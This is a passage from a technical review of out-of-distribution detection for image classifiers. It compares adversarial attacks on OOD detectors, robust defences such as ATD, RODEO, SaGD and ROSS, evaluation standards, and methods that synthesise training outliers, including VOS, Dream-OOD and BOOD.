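| PRO with generalized entropy | 29.6% | 19.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

The robust model improved both AUROC and FPR95 for PRO, softmax confidence, ASH and SCALE, and worsened both for ODIN, ViM and the Mahalanobis detector. For energy, generalized entropy and nearest neighbours, it improved AUROC but slightly worsened FPR95. PRO did not help everywhere, and on LRR it raised the FPR95 of softmax confidence on MNIST digits from 19.7% to 27.8%.

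These results seem to contradict Song and colleagues, but LRR does not involve adversarial training in their sense. LRR, or learning rate rewinding, repeatedly removes connections from a network and retrains it. The method comes from *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021), a study of compressed networks. The study trained networks on clean images, images with added noise, or images altered with AugMix, which blends several randomly modified copies of a picture. It measured robustness as accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

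The PRO paper describes LRR as adversarially robust, but its robust models come mainly from a public ranking for common corruptions. Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. Saikia (2021), in a workshop paper on compressed networks, noted that adversarial robustness usually does not carry over to other kinds of shift. The table therefore does not test whether PGD training helps PRO. The two classifiers also differ in more than robustness, and the LRR results come from one trained network, while those for the standard classifier are averages of three.

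The large gain on LRR did not recur on the other robust CIFAR-10 models. The next table shows the effect of adding PRO to generalized entropy on all four:

| Robust model | FPR95, without PRO → with PRO | AUROC, without PRO → with PRO |
|---|---|---|
| LRR | 42.9% → 19.8% | 92.1% → 95.0% |
| Group of LRR networks | 21.4% → 23.9% | 93.7% → 94.1% |
| Group of binary networks | 25.2% → 27.2% | 92.6% → 92.7% |
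| ResNeXt trained with AugMix | 24.2% → 23.9% | 93.2% → 93.4% |

Much of LRR's improvement came on images of house numbers. Generalized entropy alone accepted 63.8% of these outliers, and adding PRO reduced this to 13.0%. The other three models already detected outliers fairly well without PRO, so they had less room to improve.

PRO also helped less on classifiers with more classes. On the standard CIFAR-100 classifier, adding it to generalized entropy raised near-OOD AUROC only from 81.3% to 81.4%. On ImageNet, adding it to softmax confidence raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9%, but FPR95 on far-OOD inputs rose from 51.5% to 52.9%. Perturbation shifted the scores of ID images more when a model had more classes, which weakens the contrast PRO relies on.

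Training against corruptions has no consistent effect on outlier detection. AugMix improved softmax-based detection on ImageNet, while NoisyMix, which combines image mixing with added noise, made it worse. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged AUROC over 21 detectors, with 89.7% for AugMix, 86.4% for NoisyMix and 89.1% for the original network.

### Outliers as an aid to adversarial training

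In the other direction, Saehyung Lee and colleagues argued in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) that outliers can help adversarial training by reducing a classifier's reliance on non-robust features. They added perturbed outliers to adversarial training, with a uniform distribution over the classes as the target. This improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. They concluded that images that seem unrelated to a classifier's task can still share its non-robust features.

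A small linear classifier shows how this could work. It has two classes, and its logit gap is

gap = 2 · shape + w · texture

An image of class A has a shape value of 3 and a texture value of 0.1. Shape has a weight of 2, and ordinary training might give texture a weight w of 60, so the gap in favor of class A is 2 × 3 + 60 × 0.1 = 12. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can lower the gap by 0.4 through shape and by 12 through texture. This brings the gap to −0.4, so the classifier chooses the wrong class.

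Suppose the training data also includes an outlier with a texture of 0.1 and a shape of 0. Its gap is 6, so the classifier gives it a confidence of 99.8%, and the penalty for confident predictions on outliers pushes w down. If w falls to 5, the outlier's confidence falls to 62%. The ID image's clean gap is then 6.5, and the attack lowers it only to 5.1, so the classifier still labels the image correctly. The classifier has become more robust because the outlier contained the fragile feature without the reliable one.

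Outliers without the texture would not teach the classifier to distrust texture, and outliers with both features would teach it to distrust shape as well. Instead of distrusting texture, a deep network can learn to be uncertain when the shape is missing and still rely on texture when the shape is present. This may be why training on outliers alone does not make classifiers robust. For example, training on perturbed noise barely helped ACET tell adversarial examples from clean CIFAR-10 images.

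In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein perturbed both in-distribution images and outliers. Their method, RATIO, has the same form of objective as ALOE, but it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, with a separate limit for each kind of input.

RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers, lists a RATIO network for CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 91.1% on clean images and 72.9% under attacks of length 0.5. A network of the same architecture, adversarially trained without outliers, scores 90.8% and 69.2%. Different groups trained the two networks with different settings, so outliers may not account for the whole 3.7-point gain under attack.

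### Accuracy under distribution shift

Some work on "out-of-distribution robustness" studies whether a classifier stays accurate when the images change but the classes remain the same, rather than studying attacks or detection. *A Winning Hand*, for example, tests accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training can also affect this kind of accuracy, because it changes which features the classifier uses.

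Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a model with two features. The core feature always matches the class. The spurious feature usually matches it in the training data but may not in use, like the water behind most photographs of waterbirds. If m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the core and spurious features separate the classes, and τ is the relative weight on the spurious feature, a linear classifier's accuracy is

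Φ( (m₁ ± τ · m₂) / √(m₁ + τ² · m₂) )

Φ is the normal distribution function. The plus sign applies to images where the two features agree, and the minus sign to those where they conflict.

With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and τ = 0.5, the classifier is correct on 98% of images where the features agree but only 24% of those where they conflict. Lowering τ to 0.1 changes these figures to 92% and 72%. If the features agree in 95% of the training data, training still favours τ = 0.5 because it gives 94.6% accuracy on that data, compared with 90.5% for τ = 0.1.

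Earlier work found that adversarial training can make classifiers rely more on spurious features. Wang and colleagues examined when this happens by training one classifier, perturbing the data with its gradients, and training a second classifier on the result. When the spurious feature matched the class only moderately often, perturbations with a limit on each feature could reduce the second classifier's reliance on it. When the match was stronger, they reduced that reliance only if the core feature was easy to learn. The theory was tested on synthetic data, so it is uncertain how far it applies to deep networks and photographs.

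The result matters for OOD detection because "robust features" do not necessarily define a class. A background can be hard for an attacker to alter and still be misleading. A hardened classifier that relies on the background might confidently accept an unfamiliar object in a familiar setting, although Wang and colleagues did not test detection.

### Why the results differ

The studies of detection disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things:

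| | Song and colleagues | Krumpl and colleagues | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of robustness | PGD training at 8/255 | PGD training at many budgets | Compression and training against corruptions |
| ID data | CIFAR-10, with some tests on Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| Same architecture for robust and ordinary models | Yes | Yes | Not on CIFAR |
| Attacked outliers | In some tests | No | No |

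In both studies that used PGD training, it made clean outliers harder to detect, at least with large perturbation budgets. PRO's better results come from models with a different kind of robustness. A direct test of its central claim would compare PRO's performance on classifiers adversarially trained with a range of budgets with its performance on ordinary classifiers of similar accuracy.

In Krumpl and colleagues' data, the kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either the network (10%) or the detector (7%) did separately. A detector can therefore look good or bad depending on which network its designers used.

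Architecture and ID data can change results just as sharply without adversarial training. When Song and colleagues replaced their wide residual network with a DenseNet, outlier exposure's FPR95 on Gaussian noise rose from 0% to 99.5%. When they trained on Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 on noise rose from below 15% to 100%. Comparing one ordinary network with one robust network is therefore weak evidence about robustness in general, especially if the two also differ in architecture.

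## Stronger attacks on outlier detectors, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, most tests of robust detectors used small perturbations, attacked only one kind of input, or targeted the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) removed these limits in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* When they attacked both in-distribution images and outliers with perturbations of up to 8/255, every earlier method they tested scored below chance.

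### Attacking the whole detector

Their attack, which they call end-to-end, follows the gradient of the detection score itself. If S(x) is high for ID-like inputs, the PGD steps are:

ID image: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ S(xₜ)))

Outlier: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ S(xₜ)))

The first pushes an ID image towards rejection, and the second pushes an outlier towards acceptance.

The measured robustness of an outlier detector depends heavily on whether the attack targets the classifier or the detection score. Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained network, and its original tests used attacks on the classifier. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% under such an attack, but fell to 54.4% under an attack on the detection score.

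The next table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of outliers. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean images, and OpenMax is a detection score that recalibrates the logits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATOM and their own method, ATD, with 100 steps, and the other methods with 10.

| Method | Clean | ID attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
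|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, softmax confidence | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

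An AUROC of 0% means that the detector rated practically every attacked outlier as more ID-like than every attacked ID image. ATOM's weakness on attacked ID images is unsurprising, since its training perturbs only outliers. In its original test, ALOE kept an AUROC of 91.3% when both outliers and ID images were attacked, but the attack budget was only 1/255.

The last column is a harsh test because the two perturbations work together, which effectively doubles the budget. The appendix to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* describes attacking one side at a time as more reasonable in practice, because an operator sets the threshold in advance and an attacker has to push a given input across it regardless of other inputs. Even when only one side was attacked, no earlier method scored above 66.4% on CIFAR-10.

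### A discriminator trained on attacked features

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, has three networks. A feature extractor f, trained with HAT and then frozen, turns images into features. A generator G makes artificial features from random numbers z, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that features come from an ID image. The training outliers are photographs of food. The objective is:

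min over G, max over D: average over ID x of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of log D(f(x + δ)) ] + α · average over outliers x′ of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of log(1 − D(f(x′ + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · average over z of [ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The weight α is 0.5. PGD perturbs the ID images and the photographs of food but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. Features are easier to generate than whole images because they have far fewer dimensions.

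Removing parts of ATD shows where its robustness comes from:

| Version | Clean AUROC | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATD | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary feature extractor | 70.6% | 2.9% |
| Robust extractor, discriminator trained without attacks | 94.7% | 51.1% |
| No extractor, generator makes images | 92.3% | 56.0% |
| No extractor, generated images also perturbed | 91.6% | 54.6% |

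Even with an ordinary discriminator, a robust extractor beat every earlier method. Adversarial training on in-distribution images therefore helps detection under attack, provided a separate discriminator learns to use the extractor's features.

ATD's results also held up under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, which lowered the AUROC with both sides attacked only from 69.3% to 68.8%. ATD did worse on larger problems, scoring 55.3% on CIFAR-100 with both sides attacked and 63.5% on Tiny ImageNet at half the budget.

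### Large pretrained networks

By 2021, large pretrained networks had nearly solved some near-OOD tasks that smaller ones did poorly on. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) attacked a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Before the attack, the transformer separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0%, using the Mahalanobis distance as its score. This is slightly better than people, who score about 96%.

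The attack took up to 30 signed gradient steps on each of 128 outliers and did not change the ID images. The table shows the effect of a change of 1/255. CLIP is a network that matches images with text. As a detector, it compares an image with the names of the ID and outlier classes.

| Detection score | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
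| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the in-distribution data as a whole. Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With the relative distance, the two networks kept 69.8% and 68.5% separately and 78.6% when averaged, even though the attack targeted the average.

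Image size mattered more than either remedy. The transformer takes 384 × 384 pixel images, so Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR images. The attack in the table changed the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many pixel values. When the attack could change only the original images, the Mahalanobis score kept an AUROC of 93.1%, and the relative version lost its advantage, with 90.1%. This fits the linear account, in which many tiny changes add up. Restricting attacks to small images protects a system only if attackers cannot submit large ones.

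Attacks were no less effective on outliers that look plainly different. With house numbers as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score fell from 99.4% to 34.5% under attack. Good detection of clean outliers, near or far, is evidently a poor predictor of how well a detector catches attacked ones.

### Outliers generated for each dataset

ATD and ALOE both depend on a fixed collection of training outliers. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, replaced that collection with house numbers, digits or noise and found that both methods became much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. They concluded that the outliers should be varied and close to the ID data, and generated them from the training images:

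1. For each class name, a word-embedding model finds related words, such as "nail" for "screw". A filter removes words too close in meaning to the original. Phrases for damaged versions, such as "a broken screw", join the list.
2. The method adds noise to a training image, stopping part of the way to pure noise. The stopping point varies at random, so some images change more than others.
3. A diffusion model removes the noise step by step. At each step, a gradient from CLIP pulls the image towards one of the new words or phrases.
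4. CLIP compares the result with the original class name, and the method discards images that still match it too well.
5. The classifier trains on ID images and generated outliers, with the outliers in an extra class. PGD perturbs both kinds of image, and the extra class supplies the detection score.

Mirzaei and colleagues support the two requirements with a simple model. ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, and the outliers in training and in use follow Gaussians with centres a′ and a. All have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best robust classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between zero and a′. If θ is the angle between a and a′, and an attacker can move any input by a distance ε, the two error rates are:

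ID inputs rejected: 1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε)

Outliers accepted: 1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)

Suppose the real outliers are centred 4 units away, in the same direction as the training outliers, and ε is 0.5. If the training outliers are also 4 units away, both error rates are 6.7%. If the training outliers are 6 units away, the boundary moves outwards and the detector accepts 30.9% of the attacked real outliers.

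But moving the training outliers along the same line changes only the detector's threshold, not how it ranks inputs. The AUROC stays the same, so this argument cannot explain the AUROC gains in the experiments. The argument for variety is stronger. A detector trained on outliers that surround the data learns a boundary that encloses the data, while one trained on outliers from only one side accepts outliers on the other side.

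The experiments compared sources of outliers on a harder task, in which the ID data is a single class or kind of image. The table gives AUROC under 1,000-step PGD attacks on both ID and OOD samples. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the small images in the first two columns and 2/255 for the medical scans. Dream-OOD is another method that generates outliers with a diffusion model.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Covid-19 scans |
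|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 23.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.7% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| RODEO | 70.2% | 94.6% | 68.6% | 58.3% |

Ordinary photographs worked almost as well as RODEO's images for CIFAR-10 and slightly better for CIFAR-100 (64.5% against 61.3%). The generated outliers were most useful when no large collection of images resembled the ID data. They did not help everywhere. On photographs of industrial products, the AUROC under attack was only 14.9%.

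Without adversarial training, generated outliers gave no protection, and the AUROC under attack was 0.0% on every dataset tested. Chen and colleagues had similarly found with ATOM that choosing hard outliers without perturbing them did nothing against PGD.

RODEO's published average for CIFAR-10 under attack, 69.5%, looks barely better than ATD's 68.4%. However, RODEO's average includes the difficult CIFAR-100 outliers and ATD's does not. The next table separates them, using the scores for individual datasets:

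| ID data | Test outliers | ATD, clean | ATD, attacked | RODEO, clean | RODEO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Eight other sets | 94.3% | 68.4% | 95.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 37.1% | 75.6% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Eight other sets | 87.7% | 53.6% | 91.4% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 12.1% | 61.5% | 29.0% |

RODEO clearly improves on ATD for most outliers, especially when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. On near-OOD images, for which RODEO seems best suited, both methods still score below chance when the attacker alters both in-distribution and OOD images.

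### A sharpness-aware defence

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) introduces SaGD, a method that needs no outliers for training. SaGD trains the network adversarially and arranges its features on two curved surfaces. Because adversarial training tends to produce sharp minima, SaGD also looks for parameters that can change slightly while the loss stays low. The detection score is a test image's distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space.

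On CIFAR-10, SaGD averaged an AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 27.7% over clean images and five attacks, compared with 87.4% and 42.6% for ATD. Most of SaGD's performance came from adversarial training. Removing it raised FPR95 to 73.4%, while removing only the search for flat minima raised it to 32.4%.

The attacks were probably too weak to support these figures. Li and colleagues took them from a general toolbox and do not describe targeting the nearest-neighbour score with them. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 87.3% on clean images and 88.1% under PGD, so the attack made detection slightly easier. A worst-case attack cannot make detection easier, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. One of the attacks also did not change ATD's results on CIFAR-100 at all.

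### Scoring noisy copies

RODEO and SaGD both require training a network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed ROSS, a post-hoc detector that can use any existing detection score. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each, and scores them all. It then computes the median score, m, and the median absolute deviation, d, which is the typical distance of the scores from m. The final score is:

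S(x) = min(m, s₉₅) + max(0, m − s₉₅) · (1 + λ/d)

The threshold s₉₅ is the median score that 95% of ID validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. An input below the threshold keeps its median score. For an input above it, the excess over the threshold grows by a factor that is larger when the scores are stable.

Suppose s₉₅ is 0.6. An input with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.01 scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. With a deviation of 0.05, it would score 0.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. An outlier with a median of 0.3, which is below the threshold, scores 0.3 however stable it is. The threshold matters because a network's confidence can be consistently low on a very unfamiliar image, and raising the score for that stability would make the image look more ID-like.

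Stoica and colleagues argue that earlier perturbation-based detectors resist attacks in only one direction. ODIN raises confidence before scoring, which should help against attackers who raise the scores of outliers, while PRO lowers the score, which should help against those who lower the scores of ID images. The table gives AUROC at a budget of 4/255. fDBD is a detection score based on distance to the decision boundary.

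| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID attacked | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, ID attacked | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 28.4% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 58.5% |

The CIFAR-100 results fit this account. ODIN did better than softmax confidence on attacked outliers and worse on attacked ID images. PRO made fDBD more robust on attacked ID images and less robust on attacked outliers. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well. PRO helped against both kinds of attack, though much more on attacked ID images, and ODIN made little difference against either. ROSS was about equally robust to both kinds of attack on both datasets.

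ROSS with fDBD still gave limited protection at an attack budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 59% in each direction, with an FPR95 above 80%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was at most 44.7%. ATD had an AUROC over 83% against one-sided attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, although it was tested on different outliers.

The noise also makes clean outliers harder to detect. These CIFAR-10 figures use generalized entropy as the underlying score:

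| Noise, standard deviation | Clean AUROC | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

It is unclear how much the stability bonus contributes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raised AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made almost no difference. Stability alone had AUROCs of 34.4% and 38.4% on those two datasets, so outliers tended to have more stable scores than ID images. Stoica and colleagues do not report how the median performs under attack without the bonus.

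Under the formula, an input's score exceeds s₉₅ exactly when its median does, so a detector with threshold s₉₅ accepts the same inputs with or without the bonus. Any robustness at that threshold must therefore come from the median.

### Did ROSS face an adaptive attack?

The main experiments on ROSS ran 40 PGD steps on the underlying score, without the noise or the median. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues also tried expectation over transformation, an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, using five copies and a budget of 4/255. ROSS did about 3 points of AUROC and 7 points of FPR95 better against this attack than against ordinary PGD. They explain that averaging gives less precise gradients and offers little advantage at this noise level.

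That may be right, but an attacker who knows the whole defence can use ordinary PGD instead, so an adaptive attack that does worse than PGD has not found the worst case. Five copies also give only a rough estimate of the gradient. The noise added to a CIFAR image has a length of about 5.5, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7. ROSS therefore scores copies that are much farther from the image than the attacker can move it, and the gradient at the image itself may be a poor guide to their scores. PixelDefend had also survived its designers' own adaptive attack before other researchers defeated it.

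### Requirements for a convincing test

The five studies tested their detectors in quite different ways:

| Study | Inputs attacked | PGD steps | Target of the attack | Main budget for small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Outliers | 30 | Detection score | 1/255 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | ID, outliers and both | 10 or 100 | Detection score | 8/255 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Both | 1,000 | Detection score | 8/255 |
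| Li and colleagues | ID, outliers and both | 10 | Not specified | 8/255 |
| Stoica and colleagues | ID and outliers, separately | 40 | Underlying score, with one small adaptive test | 2/255 to 8/255 |

A convincing evaluation includes separate attacks on in-distribution (ID) images and on outliers, because a detector can resist one attack and fail completely against the other. On CIFAR-100, ATOM had an AUROC of 72.8% when the outliers were attacked but 8.9% when the ID images were attacked. The evaluation should also include FPR95, with the threshold set on clean ID images.

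An attack needs enough steps that adding more makes no difference. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* found that 10 steps were enough for HAT and OSAD, but ATD's AUROC kept falling until about 50. Even 1,000 steps make a weak attack if they are aimed at the wrong target. The attack has to target the final detection score through every part of the defence, including any random noise, and keep the most damaging result for each image. Using a well-known attack does not guarantee a strong test either. Mirzaei and colleagues had to leave out the part of AutoAttack that requires at least three outputs, because a detector has only one score.

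A realistic perturbation budget depends on image resolution. A change of 8/255 leaves CIFAR images looking much the same, while Fort's results show that a change of 1/255 can be highly effective at higher resolution. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the resolution of the attacked images.

Tables should list near-OOD results in a separate column. Under attack, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, RODEO scored 83.1% on MNIST digits but 37.8% on CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD. Averaging the two scores would suggest moderate robustness.

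## Outliers made by gradient steps and boundary crossing, 2022 to 2026

Collected photographs became the usual training outliers after 2018, but someone has to assemble a varied collection and remove every picture that shows a known class. For medical scans or industrial parts, there may be no suitable collection. From 2022, researchers went back to synthesizing outliers, with better tools than the generative adversarial networks of 2017. Several of the new methods borrow gradient steps from adversarial attacks, but almost all the evidence for them comes from tests on clean inputs.

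### Unlikely points in feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *VOS* that outliers are easier to make in feature space than in pixel space, because features have far fewer dimensions. They designed their method, virtual outlier synthesis, mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. A street photograph can contain both familiar cars and an unfamiliar moose, so it makes little sense to call the whole image in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

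VOS repeats four steps during training:

1. Average the features of the last 1,000 training objects in each class, and compute one covariance matrix for all classes. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector uses the same model.
2. Draw 10,000 random points per class from the resulting Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
3. Pass the virtual outlier through the network's last layer to get its logits and its energy E.
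4. Train the network to tell ID features from virtual outliers by their energy.

The last step uses a small extra network φ, which turns the energy into a probability:

p(ID) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

loss = average over ID features of [ −log p(ID) ] + average over virtual outliers of [ −log(1 − p(ID)) ]

VOS adds this loss to the usual one and later uses p(ID) as the detection score.

On CIFAR-10, a virtual outlier in VOS is the least likely of 10,000 points, but it is only about a quarter farther from the class average than a typical member of the class. The network that VOS used for this dataset has 128 features. If they followed the Gaussian model exactly, a typical member would lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3 from the class average, and the least likely of 10,000 points would lie at about 14.

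Du and colleagues compared several kinds of training outliers for a detector of 20 everyday objects, with other objects as the test outliers:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy as the detection score) | 83.7% |
| Pairs of ID objects blended together | 61.2% to 64.0% |
| Image regions without a labelled object | 63.5% to 77.3% |
| ID features with added noise | 66.7% to 68.0% |
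| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Pure noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

Badly chosen outliers were much worse than none. Blended objects and noisy ID features are probably too similar to real ones, so the network has to reject things it should also accept. Pure noise does not have this problem and came surprisingly close to VOS. Real photographs were still slightly better than any synthetic outliers, so the main advantage of VOS is that it doesn't require collecting outlier data.

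On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% for the plain energy score to 24.9%, and accuracy barely changed (94.7% against 94.8%). When Du and colleagues replaced the VOS loss with one that put the virtual outliers in an extra class, FPR95 for the object detector rose from 47.5% to 65.3%.

### From features to pictures

A virtual outlier is only a list of numbers, so nobody can look at it. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) turned such points into photorealistic images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Their method, Dream-OOD, uses the fact that Stable Diffusion first converts a word such as "hen" into a vector. Changing that vector slightly produces a picture of something slightly different, even if no word describes it.

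The image features therefore have to share a space with the word vectors. Let T(y) be the vector for the name of class y, z an image's feature vector scaled to length 1, and t a constant. Dream-OOD trains an image encoder to minimize

−log [ exp(T(y) · z / t) / (exp(T(1) · z / t) + … + exp(T(C) · z / t)) ]

This is the ordinary classification loss, with the similarity between the image and each of the C class names as the logits. Dream-OOD then makes the outliers:

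1. For each training image, measure the distance from its features to their k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the image is at the edge of the data.
2. Draw random points around an edge image and keep the one farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Put that point in place of the class name's vector, and let Stable Diffusion generate a picture.

Dream-OOD trains a new classifier with 1,000 pictures for each of 100 classes, using the loss from VOS. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 40.3%, compared with 74.0% for VOS and 80.2% for plain energy. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FPR95 was 38.8% for Dream-OOD, 49.0% for VOS and 48.7% for plain energy.

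These comparisons are not entirely even. Dream-OOD needs no collection of outliers, but it uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned pictures. Those pictures must include many kinds of object outside the classifier's training classes, and VOS had no such source to draw on.

Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the vector. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-100:

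| Vector given to the diffusion model | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Names of 900 other ImageNet classes | 49.9% |
| Class name plus noise trained to move away from ID features | 48.1% |
| Class name plus random noise | 45.3% |
| Halfway between two class names | 43.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% |

Pictures of real but unrelated objects helped least, which supports the view that outliers should lie near the data. Too large a random step (a variance of 0.2) also produced far-OOD pictures that helped little. Mixing two class names easily produced pictures that still showed a known class, yet this variant came second, so some mislabelled outliers are evidently tolerable.

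### Counting steps to the boundary

Dream-OOD looks for the edge of the data, which may be nowhere near the boundary between two classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, aimed for that boundary directly. Their method, also called BOOD, keeps Dream-OOD's shared space and its final training stage, but it chooses the vectors with an adversarial attack on the features:

1. Take the features z of a training image with class y, and move them in the direction that increases the classification loss ℓ:

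   zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + α · sign(∇_z ℓ(f(zₖ), y))

   Here f is the classifier and α is 0.015. This has the form of a PGD step without a perturbation budget.

2. Count the steps until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100. The count serves as the image's distance from the decision boundary.
3. Keep the 5% of images with the lowest counts.
4. Move the features of these images across the boundary in the same way, then take c more steps. The best value of c was 2.
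5. Give the resulting vectors to Stable Diffusion, which generates 1,000 pictures per class.
6. Train the classifier to separate these pictures from the ID images by their energy.

Suppose one image changes class after 4 steps and another after 60. BOOD would probably discard the second. With c = 2, it would move the first 2 steps further after the class changes, for a total of 6.

On CIFAR-100, BOOD reduced the average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.31% to 10.67%, and raised AUROC from 90.2% to 97.4%. The gain on ImageNet-100 was much smaller:

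| ID data | Test outliers | FPR95, Dream-OOD | FPR95, BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 58.8% | 5.4% |
| | Textures | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| | Scenes (Places365) | 70.9% | 40.6% |
| | Scenes (LSUN) | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| | Scenes (iSUN) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Plants and animals | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| | Textures | 54.0% | 51.9% |
| | Scenes (Places) | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| | Scenes (SUN) | 36.9% | 37.9% |
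| | Average | 38.8% | 35.4% |

The reason for the difference is unclear. BOOD has several settings that are hard to tune, and Liao and colleagues explored them mostly on CIFAR-100, so the chosen values may suit that benchmark best. On two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-100, average FPR95 fell only from 67.2% to 64.9%, so the detector still mistook most of these difficult outliers for in-distribution images.

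BOOD takes almost no extra time to run. Both methods took about 17 hours, nearly all of it spent generating the images and training on them. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on ImageNet-100.

The ablations on CIFAR-100 show how much each part of the method contributes:

| Features given to the diffusion model | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary, not moved | 99.6% | 7.8% |
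| Chosen at random, moved across the boundary | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Moved away from the class average | 40.5% | 91.6% |
| Moved by random noise | 19.0% | 95.0% |
| Full BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% |

The first row shows harmful outliers. Features that were not moved produce pictures of the known classes, and training the classifier to reject those pictures apparently taught it to reject the classes too. The classifier then scored real outliers as more in-distribution (ID) than real ID images.

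Choosing features near the boundary seems to matter more than the direction they move. Without that selection, FPR95 was four times as high. Random noise achieved about 70% of the improvement over Dream-OOD, assuming this variant started from the same selected features.

### An outlier or a member of the next class?

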